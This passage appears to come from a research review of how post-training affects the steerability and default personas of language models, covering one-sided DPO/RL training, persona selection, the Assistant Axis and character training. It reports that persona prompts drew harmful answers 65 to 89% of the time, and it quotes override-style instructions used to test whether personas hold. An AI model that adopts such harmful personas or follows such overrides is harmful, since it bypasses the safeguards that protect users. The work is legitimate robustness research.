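In the DPO runs with GPT-4.1 mini, the model's default moved almost entirely to the favoured side at every level of pressure. Steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest level but fell below 25% at the highest. So a developer can give a model a strong default and keep it steerable if the pressure is low.

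But stronger pressure did not always make steering harder. Among the Llama models trained by reinforcement learning, those trained under weak pressure were the least steerable when answering in their own words. These models may simply have been impaired. With λ at 10, they put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and a judge rejected about 30% of their written answers as malformed.

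### "Can't" against "won't"

A model that fails to follow a requested perspective might be unable to identify which answer fits it, or might identify that answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition test to separate them. When a model doesn't follow both sides of a question, they count it as a "won't" failure if the model recognises both sides and a "can't" failure if it doesn't.

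Most failures were of the "can't" kind. To test whether restoring recognition would help, the researchers trained the final Llama models only to say which answer expressed which perspective. This raised steerability from 0.9% to 95%, although the training never asked the models to adopt a perspective. The default mostly stayed the same, though it dropped to 35% in one of the twelve runs.

This shows that the loss is easy to reverse, but there are reasons to doubt that the models had stopped understanding the other side:

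- **The models did worse than chance.** A model that guessed separately for each of the two descriptions would pass the recognition test on about 25% of questions. The trained models passed on 11%, which suggests that they often picked the same answer for both descriptions.
- **They could still argue for the other side.** Late in training, the Llama models followed both instructions on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. But when they answered in their own words and the prompt asked for the disfavoured side, a judge gave them an average of 4.89 out of 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. The score before training was 6.28.
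- **Recognition and steerability sometimes moved in opposite directions.** In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but *raised* recognition from 13% to 33%.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned to give the favoured answer to almost any prompt laid out like the training questions, regardless of the instruction. This would make them fail both the recognition test and the steering test. Recognition training would help because it makes the model respond to the instruction again. Dierking and colleagues note that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, which may account for some of the recovery. But format can't be the whole explanation, because steerability also fell somewhat when the models wrote freely.

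The experiment had only one training run per setting and trained only on one-sided questions. Commercial post-training mixes many goals and usually trains models to follow varied instructions, so it probably reduces steerability much less. None of the models reasoned before choosing an option, so the experiment does show that reasoning isn't necessary for a model to become almost impossible to steer on a set of questions.

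Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent defaults from becoming one-sided. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from that mix. In two preliminary tests, while rewards pushed a model to one side of one value dimension, the penalty brought its answers on another dimension closer to the intended mix. It is not yet known whether the method keeps models steerable.

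### How character training could anchor a persona

Character training is post-training that gives a model a particular personality and set of values. It might explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept answering as an AI assistant when told to be Voldemort, while Llama 3.3 70B took on the role almost completely. Testing this would require comparing the same model with and without Anthropic's character training, but the available evidence comes from other comparisons.

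Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a strong version of this view, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Post-training would then make every other character less likely at the start, so a prompt would need to supply more evidence to bring one out. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the general idea explains.

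One of their experiments shows a trained preference spreading beyond the Assistant's own replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message in which a coin landing heads would lead to a probability puzzle and tails to a request for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

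But the influence of the Assistant persona depends on context. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a base model might.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activations in each. They then defined

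Assistant Axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. The default assistant was at one extreme, near roles such as evaluator and consultant, and bards and ghosts were at the other. Gemma's base model had nearly the same structure, so post-training probably places the model within a range of characters it learned in pretraining.

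A model's position on the axis affects how readily it takes on a role. With a prompt such as "You are an economist", an unaltered model usually kept its identity as an AI. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing activations toward the assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers while playing a role. If character training moves a model further toward that end, or holds it there more firmly, the model should resist personas.

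These three models, however, were easy to move away from the default persona. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a persona. The models also drifted away from the assistant end in long conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, even when nobody asked them to play a role. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the default persona. This is consistent with how readily Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models, took on the Voldemort persona. The study doesn't show whether Claude is more firmly tied to its default persona.

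### Experiments that train a persona

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used character training on small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic. They first trained each model to prefer a larger model's in-character answers over its own ordinary ones, then trained it on 12,000 texts it had written as the persona, including reflections on its character and conversations with itself.

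To test how firmly the personas held, the researchers added instructions that, for example, told the model to drop any role-play and respond as its real self. A separate classifier then guessed the persona from each reply. Models that were given their persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more." The classifier identified the persona with an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.95 after the full training, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had only learned from the larger model's answers. The full training therefore made the models less likely to copy the style of the earlier reply.

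These two tests are good evidence that training can make a persona hard to override with a prompt. The first is less convincing than the second, because a model that has become sarcastic by default arguably follows the instruction to respond as its "real self" when it responds with sarcasm. Neither test asked a trained model to play a different character, so a sarcastic model that ignores the tone of an earlier reply might still play Marie Curie well if prompted to.

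Making a persona the default is a separate goal from making other personas unavailable. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a persona can be nearly absent by default and still appear when a system prompt requests it, and aims to make it hard to elicit even then. A developer might want this only for harmful personas. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also resisted being Marie Curie, so if training caused the resistance, it affected harmless roles too.

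*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a hypothesis about how such an effect could spread. Training in a context close to the model's default persona may change something that all its personas share, while training under a very different persona may change only behaviour tied to that context. Character training targets the default persona, so on this account it could well affect every role the model plays. The study also found that a default persona can limit what a prompt achieves. An ordinary model still refused some harmful requests when a malicious system prompt told it to accept them all.

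### A contrary result from Olmo 3

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) found that reasoning models were easier to steer than instruction-tuned ones in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family. If post-training in general made models hard to steer, the reasoning models should have been at least as hard to steer. However, Clark steered the models by changing their internal activations instead of their prompts.

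For each model, Clark trained a small add-on that shifts the model's internal processing toward honesty or dishonesty, then tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The score, from 0 to 100, rises with changes in the intended direction and falls with changes in the wrong direction or to unrelated answers.

| | After supervised training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
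| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Preference training lowered the score in both model lines. Reinforcement learning then lowered it further in the Instruct model but raised it in the Think model. Clark hypothesizes that safety training gives the Instruct model filters that detect and block changes of persona, while training on reasoning keeps the Think model's internal structure flexible.

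The evidence for this is weak. Even in the final Think model, the intervention changed only 14.5% of the answers that involved honesty, compared with 2.5% in the Instruct model. Clark reports that scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points between training runs of the add-on, so the gap between 6.4 and 0.3 could be due to chance. The base model's score of zero also doesn't fit the idea that post-training simply removes flexibility the model already had. Clark suggests that the base model may have scored so low because it can't follow instructions.

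The Think model could be steered through its activations, but this did not carry over to prompts. Clark also prompted it to be honest or dishonest and measured how strongly its answers favoured honesty, in log-odds. Both instructions lowered the score, from 0.3 with no persona to −0.4.
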